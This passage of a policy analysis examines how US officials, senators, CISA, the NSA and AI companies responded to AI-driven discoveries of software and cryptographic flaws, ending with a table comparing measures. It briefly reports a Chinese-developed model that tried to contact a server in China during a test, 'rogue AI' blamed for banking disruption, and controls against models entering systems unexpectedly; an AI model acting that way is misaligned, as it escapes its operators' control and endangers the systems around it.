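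In November, senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on advanced AI. They warned that AI was making it easier to find and exploit flaws and that "our defences are not keeping pace". According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), they asked for faster development and deployment of defensive AI tools and for strong security standards for AI agents that act on their own. The letter was almost entirely about threats, and the senators used those threats to support both investment in defence and limits on AI agents.

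They cited the PHP flaws that AI had helped to find, but also data breaches at Japanese companies, rogue AI that they said had disrupted banking services, and a Chinese-developed model that had tried to contact a server in China during a test. Only the PHP case clearly resulted from AI vulnerability discovery, and defenders had found those flaws. The day before, the country's top homeland security official had blamed the recent outages on ageing computer systems and said they were not tied to cyberattacks.

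Two weeks later, administration officials met AI companies that had signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to set up controls to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments resemble what Cantwell and Rounds had asked for, but a link to the senators' letter is unsupported. The companies had already signed the accord, and the White House described the meeting as part of carrying it out.

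### CISA's extra work and smaller staff

The June order and Warner's bill both depend heavily on CISA. MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* reports that the Trump administration has proposed cutting hundreds of millions of dollars from the agency, which has about 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term, according to a letter published by Senate Democrats. Under Warner's bill, this smaller agency would have to finish a sector plan about every 17 days.

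Lawmakers have used both framings to argue for a stronger CISA. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, warned that AI lets smaller groups attack utilities and local governments that can't defend themselves. He also argued that defenders could "turn the tables" if the country deployed advanced models faster than attackers did. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said CISA should be growing, not shrinking.

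Neither argument had reversed the cuts to CISA when they spoke. Bacon blamed the administration for not appreciating what the agency contributes to defence, and complained that "hyper-partisanship" was getting in the way of basic work. The cuts began before Mythos was known, and new evidence about AI may do little to change a disagreement about the agency itself. This is the clearest case of a discovery result failing to bring funding under either presentation.

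CISA's access to the model is also uncertain. Axios reported in April that the agency couldn't use Mythos. Six weeks later, Trump made CISA responsible for helping other agencies, hospitals and utilities get access to such models. Some federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but Lau and colleagues don't say whether CISA was one of them.

The agency did act on the order. Its June directive gives civilian federal agencies 72 hours to patch the most dangerous flaws and lets them defer less urgent ones. A flaw qualifies for the short deadline only if it meets four conditions:

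1. Someone can reach it from the open internet.
2. Attackers are already using it.
3. They can automate the attack.
4. A successful attack would give an outsider control of the system.

The link between CISA's policy and AI discovery is documented, because the agency cited AI tools that shorten the time between discovery and attack. But a serious flaw found by Mythos doesn't qualify for the short deadline if nobody has attacked it yet. CISA thus responded to the large number of discoveries partly by identifying which flaws could wait. This is reasonable when attackers use so few of the flaws that researchers publish, and it costs less than trying to fix everything at once.

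The evidence for such measures sometimes changed as people repeated it. Anthropic had reported that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws when they scanned their own code with Mythos. Lau and colleagues, discussing the directive, described these as critical flaws in open-source software, found in a single month. The difference affects policy because the volunteers who maintain open-source software have been much slower than companies to fix flaws.

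### The reported request to pause cryptography research

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Officials had to respond to a different kind of discovery, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than the code. An ordinary patch can't remove them, so everyone who uses an affected method has to replace it.

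The NSA had reportedly already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the agency wanted such work limited to small, tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with it. Citing the Financial Times, the article says the request followed a new discovery, separate from a theoretical attack that Anthropic had made public that week. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC confirmed that a discovery had caused concern and called it "valid", but said there was no immediate danger.

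The NSA did not immediately comment, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*. The discovery plausibly prompted the request, but it is much less clear whether the threat framing did. The agency reportedly made the request before rumours about the discovery reached the public. It also has cryptographers who can judge a mathematical result, so a persuasive summary should influence it less than it would a bank executive.

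The agency's own interests may have mattered too. The NSA collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and it had kept the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack secret for years. It might want control over vulnerability findings for both spying and defense, though nothing public shows that this was a reason for the request.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in the research. They argued that testing models early gives defenders time to prepare, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography.

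The same discoveries led to defensive work. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement that day about AI companies' discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Both the government and the companies cited the discoveries, so this link is documented.

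Officials also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They could still ask people to hurry, because replacing encryption throughout a large organisation takes a long time. But someone who heard only one of these messages could conclude that there was an emergency or that they could relax.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusion that followed. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared. On 5 December the government and the two companies issued coordinated statements to calm the public. The White House promoted the companies' statement, and an official said, "Bank accounts are not being drained". By then, officials were treating the way a discovery was presented as a problem in itself, because a badly worded warning could cause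 losses before any attack.

### How well the simple prediction holds up

The measures differ in what they did and in how strongly the record connects them to a discovery result:

| Measure | Main framing | Effect on AI models or research | Help for defenders | Link to a discovery result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's open-source release | Opportunity | None | Free tools | Unsupported |
| DARPA's extra prizes | Opportunity | None | $1.4 million | Plausible |
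| June executive order | Both | Voluntary tests and early access | Clearinghouse and tools, no new money | Plausible |
| June export controls | Threat | Two models offline, restored in stages over 18 days | None | Documented |
| Glasswing's expansion | Both | Wider access for vetted users | A model for scanning and patching | Documented |
| ENISA's access | Threat | Wider access, if terms agreed | The same model | Plausible |
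| CISA's 72-hour rule | Threat | None | Clearer priorities for patching | Documented, for AI tools in general |
| Warner's June bill | Threat | None | Updated plans, no stated funding | Documented |
| Cantwell and Rounds letter | Threat | Proposed standards for AI agents | Proposed defensive tools | Documented |
| NSA's reported request | Unknown | Proposed limits on research | None | Plausible |
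| Faster change of encryption | Threat, with reassurance | None | Earlier replacement of weak methods | Documented |

The last column concerns the discoveries, not how they were presented. There is no documented link between the framing itself and policy, because nobody has shown that the same officials would have decided differently after hearing the same facts with a different emphasis. The export controls are the closest case, since the two sides described one demonstration in opposite ways, but the two sides may also have had different information.

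The evidence mostly contradicts the prediction about threats. Among the measures that people justified mainly with warnings, only the export controls removed anyone's access to a model. Most of the others were requests for defenders to patch, plan or replace old systems. Speakers who stress the attacker still have to propose a response, and in cybersecurity the obvious one is usually better defence.

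There is little evidence for or against the prediction about opportunities. DARPA's prizes brought new money, but $1.4 million is less than 1% of the cuts proposed for CISA. The June order created a large defensive programme without funding it, and CISA's budget had not been restored despite both the warnings and the hopes about Mythos.

Each decision-maker's powers explain the measures better than framing does. DARPA runs contests, so it offered prizes. Anthropic controlled access to a model and extended it, while the Commerce Department used its power over exports to cut access off. Senators without a majority for new spending wrote letters and introduced bills about planning. The government responded with a voluntary scheme after Bessent heard warnings about Mythos in the spring, but with an immediate ban after he heard warnings about a jailbreak in June. The difference may have depended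 less on how frightening the warnings were than on whether a product was on sale, as one was by June, that one department could order off the market in an afternoon.
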